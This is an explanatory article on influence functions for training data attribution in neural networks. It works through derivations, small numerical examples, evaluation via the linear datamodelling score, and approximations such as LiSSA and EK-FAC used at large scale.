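# Influence functions for trained neural networks and their use with variational posteriors

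## Background: training, retraining and uncertainty about parameters

An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. Machine-learning researchers use it to find, without retraining a neural network, which training examples contributed to a particular output. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used it to debug models, find errors in datasets and construct attacks that alter the training data.

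The standard influence formula starts from a single trained network, with one value for each parameter. Some training methods instead learn a probability distribution over the parameters, with a best guess and a spread for each, and a training example's influence can also be estimated from that distribution. It is hard to judge whether the spread adds anything useful without a clear idea of what training does, what retraining would show, and what uncertainty about the parameters means.

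### Loss and curvature

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier may have thousands or millions of them, and a large language model may have billions. The full list of parameters is written θ. For a training example z, the loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on z when its parameters are θ. The total training loss L(θ) is the sum of the losses over all n training examples, and training is a search for a θ that makes this sum small. Many papers, including Koh and Liang's, divide the sum by n and call the result the empirical risk. This doesn't move the minimum, but it divides every derivative by n, which can make two formulas seem to disagree.

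A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, and three training examples, the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², the total loss is lowest at θ = 3, the mean of the examples.

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter. At θ = 3 the three examples have slopes of 2, 1 and −3. These add up to zero at the minimum, where a small decrease in θ lowers the loss on the 1 and the 2 by about as much as it raises the loss on the 6. In a real network the gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each training example has its own list.

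The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, or how sharply the loss curves. Here it equals 3 everywhere. Near a minimum θ* most smooth losses look like a bowl,

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½h(θ − θ*)²,

where h is the curvature. With h = 3, moving θ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.015. With h = 300 the same move raises it by 1.5. Now tilt the bowl a little by adding an extra pull of strength g. The bottom shifts by g/h, so a pull of 0.3 moves it by 0.1 in the shallow bowl and by only 0.001 in the steep one.

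With many parameters, the curvature becomes a square table of second derivatives called the Hessian. The entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope along parameter j changes as parameter k moves. For a million parameters, the table has a trillion entries. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, note that a network's Hessian is typically rank deficient. This means that the bowl is flat in some directions, where h is zero and g/h is undefined.

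### The model without one example

Influence functions estimate how a model would have differed if a given example had not been in its training set. Researchers usually want to know how the loss on one particular input or output, called the query, or the model's answer to it, would change.

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's effect directly, by removing the example, training again and comparing the results. In the three-number model, removing the 6 moves θ from 3 to 1.5, removing the 2 moves it to 3.5, and removing the 1 moves it to 4. A network can be retrained in the same way, but from either of two starting points. A cold start begins from random parameters, and a warm start continues from the parameters already trained. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, point out that the two agree when the loss is smooth and convex (shaped like a single bowl),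 but that they are not guaranteed to agree for a network.

Retraining without each example in turn takes one training run per example. Koh and Liang's version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 55,000 training images, so this would take 38 days at one minute per run. The language-modelling test in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) has 232,585 training sequences of text, which would take more than 26 years at an hour per run.

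Even with enough money to retrain the network, the effect of removing one example is hard to measure, because training is random. Two runs on identical data give different networks if they start from different parameters and see the examples in a different order. As an invented illustration, suppose that removing an example changes a query's loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the change with a standard error of 0.0005, half its size, would take 20,000 runs with the example and another 20,000 without it. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of data influence in reinforcement learning (where a model learns from the results of its own actions), reports an "extremely low signal-to-noise ratio" for single examples.

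Statisticians ran into the cost of refitting long before anyone trained a large network, and the shortcut is theirs. The jackknife, an old method for judging how variable an estimate is, omits each observation in turn and recomputes. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a memorandum at Bell Laboratories, proposed giving the observation only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the difference goes to zero, which turns a refit into a derivative. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" in order to find estimators that a few bad observations could not wreck. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far a regression's coefficients move when one point goes, and showed that a single fit to the full data gives the exact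 answer for every point. In his employment data for 1947 to 1962, the year that mattered most was 1951, although 1956 lay furthest from the fitted line once he had standardised the errors. Cook (1986) was lukewarm about Hampel's curve as a foundation for such diagnostics, since it depends on a true underlying distribution. Koh and Liang then carried the derivative over to neural networks in 2017, with numerical methods that avoid ever writing the Hessian down. (The older name survives: Giordano and Stephenson (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, prove error bounds for the same linear approximation in finite samples.)

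### Testing scores against retrained models

A shortcut needs a check, and for networks leave-one-out retraining is a poor one, being both expensive and noisy. People sometimes just look at the examples with the highest scores and ask whether they seem relevant. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, consider this subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike without one having much effect on how the model treats the other. They proposed the linear datamodelling score, or LDS, which removes many examples at once. For one query it works like this:

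1. Use the method under test to give every training example a score for the query.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half the data.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
4. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
5. Rank the subsets by prediction and by recorded output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

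The average over many queries is the method's LDS. A score of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means its order is no better than chance.

Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have scores 3, 1, 0 and −2. Summing the scores in each subset gives predictions of 4, 3, 1 and −2 for AB, AC, AD and CD. If the retrained models give outputs of 2.1, 2.4, 0.9 and 0.2, the method has swapped the top two subsets and ranked the other two correctly, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Multiplying every score by ten would not change this. The LDS tests the order of the predictions, not their size, so a method can do well on it and still be badly wrong about how much an output will change.

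It also assumes that effects are additive. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example where they aren't. There are four groups of training data, and the outcome is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Of the six possible pairs of groups, {1,2} and {3,4} give 0 and the other four give 1. If we predict each pair's outcome by adding its groups' scores, the average prediction is the same for the pairs that give 0 as for the pairs that give 1, whatever the scores are. So no set of individual scores can rank every pair that gives 1 above every pair that gives 0.

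Removing half the data changes an output much more than removing one example does, but the randomness of training still lowers the correlation. If that randomness contributes as much variance to the outputs as the choice of subset does, even a perfect predictor reaches a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71. Averaging five runs per subset would raise that to 0.91. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) therefore retrains several times on each subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the target as the expected output over training randomness and derives corrections for the remaining noise. Two LDS figures are therefore comparable only if the subsets and the number of repeats match.

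All of this takes a lot of compute, though far less than retraining without each example in turn. Park and colleagues find 100 to 500 retrained models enough in practice. *RL-IF* used 100 subsets with 32 runs each, or 3,200 retrainings. *Datamodels* (2022) fits the scores directly to the retrained models instead of using the shortcut. This predicts well, but according to Park and colleagues it may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs.

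### Two kinds of sensitivity

An example's influence on a query is the product of two sensitivities that people easily conflate. The first is how far the fitted parameters θ move when the example gets more weight. The second is how much the query's loss or output changes when θ moves.

In the three-number model, removing the 6 lowers θ by 1.5. This lowers a query output of 2θ by 3, but an output of 0.01θ by only 0.015. With many parameters, one multiplies each parameter's sensitivity to the example by the output's sensitivity to that parameter and adds up the products, which can cancel if their signs differ.

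When the training loss curves steeply along a parameter, the loss is highly sensitive to that parameter, but removing one training example barely changes the parameter's value. This is because even a small change would sharply increase the loss on the remaining examples. Koh and Liang describe the inverse of the Hessian as measuring the other training points' "resistance" to the removal.

### Uncertainty about parameters

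Ordinary training returns one value of θ, but other values may fit the data nearly as well. Bayesian statistics accounts for them with a probability distribution over θ. The prior distribution describes how plausible each θ is before the data are observed. Multiplying the prior at each θ by the probability of the observed data under that θ, then rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior.

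Many common training losses are the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to an example. With such a loss, the posterior is proportional to the prior times e^(−L(θ)), where L(θ) is the sum of the losses on the training examples, not the average, so among parameters with equal prior density, those with lower loss are more plausible.

The three-number model fits this if each number is θ plus bell-shaped noise of variance 1. With a flat prior, one that favours no value, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 3, and its variance is 1/3, one divided by the curvature of the total loss. The total loss is 1.5 higher at θ = 4 than at its minimum, θ = 3, so 4 is about 0.22 times as plausible as 3.

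Suppose there are a hundred 1s, a hundred 2s and a hundred 6s. The mean is still 3, but the curvature is 300 and the posterior variance is 1/300. The value 4 now has a loss 150 higher than the minimum, which makes it extremely improbable. Data pin a parameter down when moving it away from its best value makes the fit much worse, leaving little probability for other values. High curvature also limits how far one example can move the parameter. Removing a single 6 from the 300 numbers shifts θ by only 0.01, almost exactly the posterior variance times that example's pull of 3.

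Posterior variance and sensitivity to the data increase together, at least when the loss is bowl-shaped, but a network's loss rarely is. It can have many minima, and where it is flat, only the prior constrains the parameter. The exact posterior then can't be computed, so methods that learn a distribution use a simpler one to approximate it. The posterior also differs from the distribution of networks produced by repeated training runs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) presents as a hypothesis that retraining approximates Bayesian inference, in which case influence computed from a posterior should score well on the LDS.

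## The influence function: definition, derivation and a worked example

Jaeckel's idea was to give an observation slightly less weight instead of removing it. For a model trained by minimising a loss, the resulting derivative takes only a few lines of calculus. Take a training example z, give its loss an extra weight ε, and train on

L(θ) + εℓ(z, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary training loss, ε = −1 removes the example by cancelling its term in L, and ε = 1 counts the example twice. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss, so θ(0) is the trained model θ*. The influence of z on the parameters is the derivative of θ(ε) with respect to ε at ε = 0.

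### Deriving the formula

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate the left-hand side with respect to ε. The gradient of L changes only because θ moves, and the Hessian H converts a movement of θ into a change of gradient, so this term contributes H(dθ/dε). The other term contributes ∇ℓ(z, θ), because ε itself grows, plus a piece with a factor of ε in front, which vanishes at ε = 0. The sum has to stay at zero, so

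H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

This is the tilted bowl's shift of g/h again, with multiplication by the inverse of H in place of division by h.

The calculation assumes that θ(ε) has a derivative. The implicit function theorem justifies this assumption if the gradient is continuously differentiable and H is invertible, since exactly one smooth path of solutions then passes through θ* near ε = 0. The online tutorial *Influence functions* uses this argument. Koh and Liang derive the same formula by expanding the gradient around θ* and keeping only the terms proportional to ε.

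Let q(θ) be the loss on a query. By the chain rule,

dq/dε = −∇q(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

This number is the influence of z on the query. Any smooth function of the parameters, such as the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, can replace q.

### Signs and scaling

A positive influence on a query's loss means extra weight on the example raises that loss, so the example is harmful for the query, while a negative influence means it helps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) interpret the sign this way in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1, which reverses the sign, so the linear estimate of the resulting parameter change is +H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

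Papers use different sign and scaling conventions. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use "influence" for the predicted effect of removal. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, subtract ε times the example's loss instead of adding it. Both therefore have a plus sign where the formula above has a minus. Koh and Liang keep the minus, but because they average the loss, their derivative is n times larger and removal means ε = −1/n. The estimated effect of removing an example is the same under all these conventions.

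### What the derivation assumes

The trained parameters have to be at a minimum of the loss, including any penalty on large parameters used in training. If training stopped early, the gradient isn't zero and the first equation fails at ε = 0. If the loss has several minima, the derivative describes how the current minimum moves, but retraining may end up in a different one. Koh and Liang rule this out by assuming that the loss is strictly convex.

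H must be invertible, which at a minimum of the loss means that the loss curves upward in every direction. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, all parameter values along a line fit equally well, so the change in the minimum is not uniquely defined.

The loss must also be twice differentiable. Koh and Liang tested this requirement on a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there, forming a sharp corner. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner. The influence estimates considerably exaggerated the effect of removing an example. When Koh and Liang smoothed the corner for the influence calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

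Finally, the change in the example's weight has to be small. The derivative is exact for an infinitesimal change, but estimating the effect of removing an example requires extrapolating linearly to ε = −1. Neural networks usually violate several of these assumptions, and the worked example below shows that violating the last one can make the estimate inaccurate even when a model satisfies all the others.

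### How data move parameters, and how parameters move outputs

The formula multiplies the two sensitivities described earlier: −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*) is the parameters' response to the example, and ∇q(θ*) is the query's response to the parameters. To see how the curvature enters, describe the parameters by the Hessian's eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on, which are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λₖ. The influence then splits into one term per direction:

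dq/dε = −Σₖ (∇q·uₖ)(∇ℓ·uₖ)/λₖ.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Example A has a gradient of 10 along the first parameter and 0 along the second. Example B has a gradient of 0 along the first and 1 along the second. Per unit of extra weight, A moves the parameters by 10/100 = 0.1 and B moves them by 1/1 = 1, so B has ten times the effect even though its gradient is a tenth the size. A gradient of a given size moves the parameters furthest when it lies along the direction where the loss is flattest. That movement affects a query's loss only if the query's loss changes along the same direction. If it depends only on the first parameter, B has no influence on it.

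When the loss is flat along a direction, it is often because few training examples depend on that direction. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The dataset included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the other children, leaving four, and the retrained model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients would not have revealed this, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. The loss was presumably quite flat along that coefficient, because only four of the thousands of training patients provided much information about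 it.

### A regression with three points

We fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 5). The prediction at x is θx, and the slope θ is the only parameter. The loss on each point is ½(θx − y)². Its gradient is xe, where e = θx − y is the prediction error, and its curvature is x². The total curvature is H = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the best slope is (1 + 4 + 15)/14 = 20/14 ≈ 1.429.

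At the third point the line predicts 4.286 instead of 5, so the error is −0.714 and the gradient is −2.143. The point's influence on the slope is 2.143/14 = 0.153, so the linear estimate of the change in slope from removing it is −0.153. But the two remaining points lie exactly on a line of slope 1.000, so the true change is −0.429, nearly three times the estimate.

| Point | Error e | Gradient xe | Leverage x²/14 | Estimated change in slope on removal | Exact change |
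|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| (2, 2) | 0.857 | 1.714 | 0.286 | 0.122 | 0.171 |
| (3, 5) | −0.714 | −2.143 | 0.643 | −0.153 | −0.429 |

The estimate is wrong because it divides by the curvature of all three points, which is 14. Removing the third point removes both its pull on the slope and its 9 units of curvature, leaving 5. The correct result is −2.143/5 = −0.429, which equals the estimate divided by 1 − 9/14.

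Statisticians call the fraction 9/14 the point's leverage. With several features, the leverage is h = xᵀH⁻¹x, and removing a point from a least-squares fit always changes the parameters by the linear estimate divided by 1 − h. Nickl and colleagues derive this and also show how the rate of change varies as the point's weight is reduced. As the third point's weight falls from 1 to 0, the rate at which the slope changes grows from 0.153 to 1.2, because the remaining data constrain the slope less and less. The influence function uses only the initial rate, 0.153, whereas the average rate over the whole interval is 0.429, which equals the exact change.

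Estimating influence on a query's loss adds a further error. Suppose the query is a new point, (4, 6). The line predicts 5.714, so the loss is 0.041, and its derivative with respect to the slope is 4 × (−0.286) = −1.143. The third point's influence on the query's loss is −1.143 × 0.153 = −0.175, so the point is helpful, and removing it should raise the loss by 0.175. The actual rise is 1.959. Even with the exact change in slope, the chain rule would give only 0.490, because the query's loss gets steeper as the prediction moves away from 6.

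A dataset of three points is an extreme case. In a regression without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, as they do in the table, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 20 parameters and 20,000 examples the average is 0.001, and the correction hardly matters for most points, but it matters a lot when there are about as many features as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested this on logistic regressions whose inputs were features from frozen neural networks. In one experiment they added a mislabelled picture, such as an automobile labelled as a truck, to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that picture. The ordinary influence estimates tended to be too small. Dividing them by one minus a version of leverage suited to logistic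 regression brought them much closer to the true changes, with almost no extra computation.

### Prediction error times prediction variance

How much does removing a point change the prediction at that same point? In the regression the slope changes by (xe/H)/(1 − h), and multiplying by x gives

change in prediction = he/(1 − h),

which is close to he when the leverage is small.

When the noise has variance 1 and the prior is flat, as in the three-number model, leverage is also the posterior variance of the prediction. The posterior variance of the slope is 1/H, so the variance of the prediction θx is x²/H, which is h. The effect of a point on its own prediction is therefore roughly the prediction error times the prediction variance. Nickl and colleagues give an exact version, which multiplies the original error by the variance of the prediction under the model fitted without the point. For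 the third point that variance is 9/5 = 1.8, and 1.8 × (−0.714) = −1.286, which matches the fall in the prediction from 4.286 to 3.

Because it is a product, neither factor is a good substitute for influence. The point with the largest error in the table is the second one, but removing the third moves the line two and a half times as far. To separate influence from leverage, add a fourth point exactly on the fitted line at x = 10. Its leverage is 100/114, or 0.877, far above the others, yet removing it leaves the slope exactly where it was. (It does matter in a different way. With the fourth point in the data, removing the third changes the slope by only −0.020, where before it was −0.429.)

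The size of an example's gradient is also a poor guide to its influence. When a model has only one parameter, influence on that parameter is proportional to the gradient, but examples A and B above show that this need not hold with two. Comparing the gradients of the example and the query without the inverse Hessian doesn't solve the problem. Koh and Liang tried this comparison on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap to some extent. When they included the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

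### Removing several examples at once

All the linear estimates use the same H, so the estimate for removing a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. The true effects don't add up this way. In the three-point regression, removing the second point changes the slope by 0.171 and removing the third changes it by −0.429, which sum to −0.257. Removing both leaves only the point (1, 1) and a slope of 1, a change of −0.429. Once the third point is removed, removing the second makes no difference, because it lies on the line through the first. The summed linear estimate is −0.031, which is too small by a factor of 14. The curvature falls by the same factor when both points are removed.

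Near-duplicates are a common case. Adding a second copy of (3, 5) to the data raises the slope to 1.522. Removing one copy then lowers it by only 0.093, because the other copy still pulls the slope up. Removing both lowers it by 0.522, or 5.6 times as much. For k identical examples, dividing the summed estimate by 1 − kh gives the exact change, where h is the leverage of a single copy. Koh and colleagues prove a similar formula for linear classifiers, where it approximates the retrained model.

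Despite these errors, influence functions can still rank large groups of training examples by the effect of removing them. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including ones for spam filtering, hospital readmission and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the test hard, they chose most groups to be as coherent as possible, for example by clustering similar examples or by picking those with the largest influence on a test point. They then retrained without each group. The predicted effects were often far too small, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. On a sixth dataset, of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, they removed each worker's contributions in turn and found rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86.

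They could not explain why the ranking held up so well. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins offer a reason. If most examples have similar leverage, dividing by one minus the leverage multiplies all the estimates by about the same number, which changes their size but not their order.

When leverages differ a lot, influence estimates can also put effects in the wrong order. Rubinstein and Hopkins found this for groups of data in a classifier of cats and dogs, where the ratio of actual to predicted effect varied widely between groups chosen in different ways.

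The linear estimate can even have the wrong sign when a model has two or more parameters. Suppose the curvature is 10 along both parameters, a group's summed gradient is (1, 1), and the query's gradient is (3, −2). The linear estimate for removing the group moves each parameter by 0.1 and raises the query by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If the group accounts for 1 unit of the curvature along the first parameter and 8 along the second, removing it leaves curvatures of 9 and 2. The parameters then move by 0.111 and 0.5, and the query falls by 0.667. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic datasets where the estimate has the wrong sign in this way.

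Recomputing the curvature without the group, as in this example, is called a Newton step. It is exact for a quadratic loss, and Koh and colleagues found it very accurate on most of their datasets, but it requires a new inverse Hessian for every group, which the influence estimate does not. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, compared the accuracy of the two estimates for logistic regression with normally distributed features. For k randomly chosen examples and d features, the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step is larger than the Newton step's own error by a factor of about √(d/k) + √(k/d), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 features and one example removed, this factor is about 10.

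Some corrections take less computation. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term, which improved the correlation with retraining in linear models. Rubinstein and Hopkins keep the simple sum, but correct each example for its leverage and then multiply by n/(n − k), since removing a random quarter of the data also removes about a quarter of the curvature. On film reviews, with features from a frozen language model, their estimate was much closer to the result of retraining than the ordinary influence estimate, especially when they removed many examples.

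## Computing influence in networks with many parameters

A regression with 20 parameters has a 400-entry Hessian, which a laptop can invert almost instantly. The 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and takes up about 60 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Zhu and Cangelosi note that with p parameters and n training examples, computing the Hessian takes on the order of np² operations and inverting it takes on the order of p³.

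However, the influence formula needs only the product of the inverse with a gradient. Because H is symmetric, that gradient can be the query's. Once s = H⁻¹∇q(θ*) is computed, the influence of each training example z is −s·∇ℓ(z, θ*). This takes one linear solve per query instead of one per training example. The vector s, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product, has only p entries, so it takes no more memory than the network's parameters. Finding s and computing the gradient of every training example still take a lot of computation.

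### Solving without the matrix

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. For a small step r,

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + rv) − ∇L(θ)]/r,

which takes two gradients and no matrix. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes a network's gradients, can produce the product without the error that a finite step introduces: it differentiates the single number ∇L(θ)·v. Either way, the cost is a small multiple of the cost of a gradient.

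This gives Hv, but influence requires H⁻¹v, so the task is to solve Hs = v using only products with H. The conjugate gradient method treats this as a search for the lowest point of the bowl ½sᵀHs − sᵀv, whose slope, Hs − v, is zero at the solution. It works like this:

1. Start at s = 0. The residual r = v − Hs then equals v, and the first search direction d is r.
2. Move along d to the lowest point on that line, which lies at a distance of rᵀr/dᵀHd in units of d.
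3. Recompute the residual.
4. Add a multiple of the old direction to the new residual, chosen so that moving along the result doesn't undo the earlier progress. Use this as the next direction and return to step 2.

For a Hessian H with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and v = (3, 0), the first step reaches s = (1.5, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, −1.5). The next direction is (0.75, −1.5), and the second step reaches the exact solution, (2, −1). With p parameters the method may need p steps to be exact, but far fewer often give a good approximation. However, step 4 relies on H being the same every time, so each product needs the whole training set, and products computed from small random batches spoil the method.

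LiSSA, the algorithm that Koh and Liang used, copes with random batches. It is based on the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which works for any a between 0 and 2. For a = 0.5 the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The same series inverts a matrix once a factor α has scaled its eigenvalues to between 0 and 1:

H⁻¹v = α[v + (I − αH)v + (I − αH)²v + …].

Starting with r = v and repeatedly replacing r with v + r − αHr adds up the terms. After enough repetitions, αr is close to H⁻¹v. Each repetition takes one Hessian-vector product, computed on a fresh batch.

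The series can need a very large number of repetitions. Suppose H has eigenvalues 10 and 0.001, so that α can't be much above 0.1. With α = 0.1, the first term gives the exact answer along the steep direction. Along the flat direction, each repetition removes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining error, so getting within 1% of the answer takes about 46,000 repetitions. If the second eigenvalue were −0.001, the terms would grow and the series would diverge. Conjugate gradients would also be unreliable, because the method looks for the lowest point of a surface, and a surface that curves downwards has none.

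### Gauss-Newton curvature and damping

Negative eigenvalues are common in practice, because training usually stops before the network reaches a minimum. Most influence methods for networks therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, written G. Suppose a network has one parameter and one output f(θ). The second derivative of its loss is

ℓ″(f)·f′(θ)² + ℓ′(f)·f″(θ).

Gauss-Newton keeps the first term and drops the second. In effect, it treats the output as linear in the parameters but keeps the loss's curvature in the output. The usual losses are convex in the output, so G has no negative eigenvalues.

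For example, let f(θ) = θ² with a target of 1 and a loss of ½(θ² − 1)². At θ = 0.5 the two terms are 1 and −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5, while the Gauss-Newton value is 1. At θ = 1 the network fits the target exactly, so the second term vanishes and both values are 4. The replacement is therefore most accurate where the errors are small or the network is nearly linear.

For a classifier or language model trained in the standard way, G also equals the Fisher information, the average of gradient products when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) stresses that using the training labels instead gives a different and worse matrix, the empirical Fisher. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's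 raw score for that label is −0.1 if the correct label is used and 0.9 if the other is used. Weighting the squares of these derivatives by the model's probabilities gives the true curvature, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Using only the training label gives 0.01, one ninth of the true value.

G can still have eigenvalues of zero or nearly zero. Damping adds a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue, so the inverse always exists. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.001 and damping of 0.1, the inverse along the steep direction falls from 0.1 to 0.099, a loss of 1%. Along the flat direction it falls from 1,000 to 9.9, a loss of 99%. Damping barely affects directions with curvature well above λ and almost wipes out the extra weight that the inverse gives to directions well below it. (It also changes what the score estimates, because it penalises movement away from the trained parameters.)

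Damping also makes LiSSA much faster. The two damped eigenvalues are 10.1 and 0.101, and LiSSA now needs about 460 repetitions to get within 1% along the flat direction.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping the series early has a similar effect to increasing the damping. After J terms, the result is roughly what a damping of λ + 1/(αJ) would give. In the example, stopping at 100 terms adds about 0.1 to the effective damping, which doubles it. Along the flat direction, this approximation predicts 5.0, while the truncated series gives 6.3 and the full series gives 9.9.

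Wang and colleagues computed influence on two small image classifiers, trained on MNIST and on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), with very light damping of 0.0001. They then kept only the part of the solution in directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Higher thresholds gave a lower LDS, so the flat directions matter. As more terms of the series were added, the components in steep directions converged first, and the LDS kept rising as those in flat directions converged. Heavy damping or a short series may therefore remove much of what makes the inverse useful, at least in these classifiers.

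### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Iterative methods have to start again for every query. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds an approximation of G that takes little compute to invert and can be reused for every query. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training.

Consider one layer of a network, which multiplies its input a by a table of weights W to produce s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ, because that weight affects only output i, in proportion to input j. The curvature entry linking this weight to the one in row k and column l is therefore the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ over the data. K-FAC approximates the average of this product by a product of averages:

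E[aⱼaₗ gᵢgₖ] ≈ E[aⱼaₗ] · E[gᵢgₖ] = Aⱼₗ · Sᵢₖ.

The matrix A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has 10¹² entries and takes up 4,000 gigabytes. A and S have 10⁶ entries each and together take up 8 megabytes.

Inverting the block is just as simple. If V is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged as a table with the same shape as W, then the inverse block times the gradient is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. Inverting the two small matrices A and S takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations, while inverting the full block would take 10¹⁸.

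K-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers and treats a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients. The second approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose a layer has a single weight and sees two equally common examples, one with input a = 1 and output gradient g = 2, the other with a = 3 and g = 0. The average of a² is 5 and the average of g² is 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 10, but the true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 2.

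EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs part of this error. Pairing each eigenvector of S with each eigenvector of A gives the eigenvectors of the K-FAC block, a million of them for the layer above. K-FAC's eigenvalue for a pair is the product of the two separate eigenvalues. EK-FAC discards these products and measures the mean square of the actual gradient along each of the million directions. In the one-weight layer this gives 2, the right answer. The procedure is:

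1. Run through a sample of the data, averaging products of inputs to get A and products of output gradients to get S.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both, as the columns of tables Q_A and Q_S.
3. Run through data again and measure the mean squared gradient along each pair of eigenvectors. Store the results in a table Λ with the same shape as W.
4. For each query, compute Q_SᵀVQ_A, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus λ, then multiply by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

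Damping takes no extra work, since it only adds λ to the divisor. But EK-FAC still takes its eigenvectors from K-FAC, and correcting the eigenvalues can't fix errors in the eigenvectors or restore the omitted interactions between layers. More data won't remove these errors. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA on large models, but their bound assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exactly right. LiSSA, by contrast, approaches the true damped solution with enough iterations and small enough batch noise.

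### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

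A transformer applies the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word), so the gradient for a passage is a sum of products, one per token. For 512 tokens, the mean square of this sum would be 512 times that of one term if the terms were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues estimated A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues from the summed gradients, which at least makes the curvature correct along the chosen directions. They set each layer's damping to a tenth of its mean eigenvalue. In the example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.001, the damping would be 0.5 and the flat direction would keep 0.2% of its undamped weight.

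For a square weight matrix, the approximation takes three times as much memory as the weights themselves, and 5.25 times as much if one side of the matrix is four times as long as the other. For the largest models, Grosse and colleagues had to split the approximation's matrices into smaller blocks.

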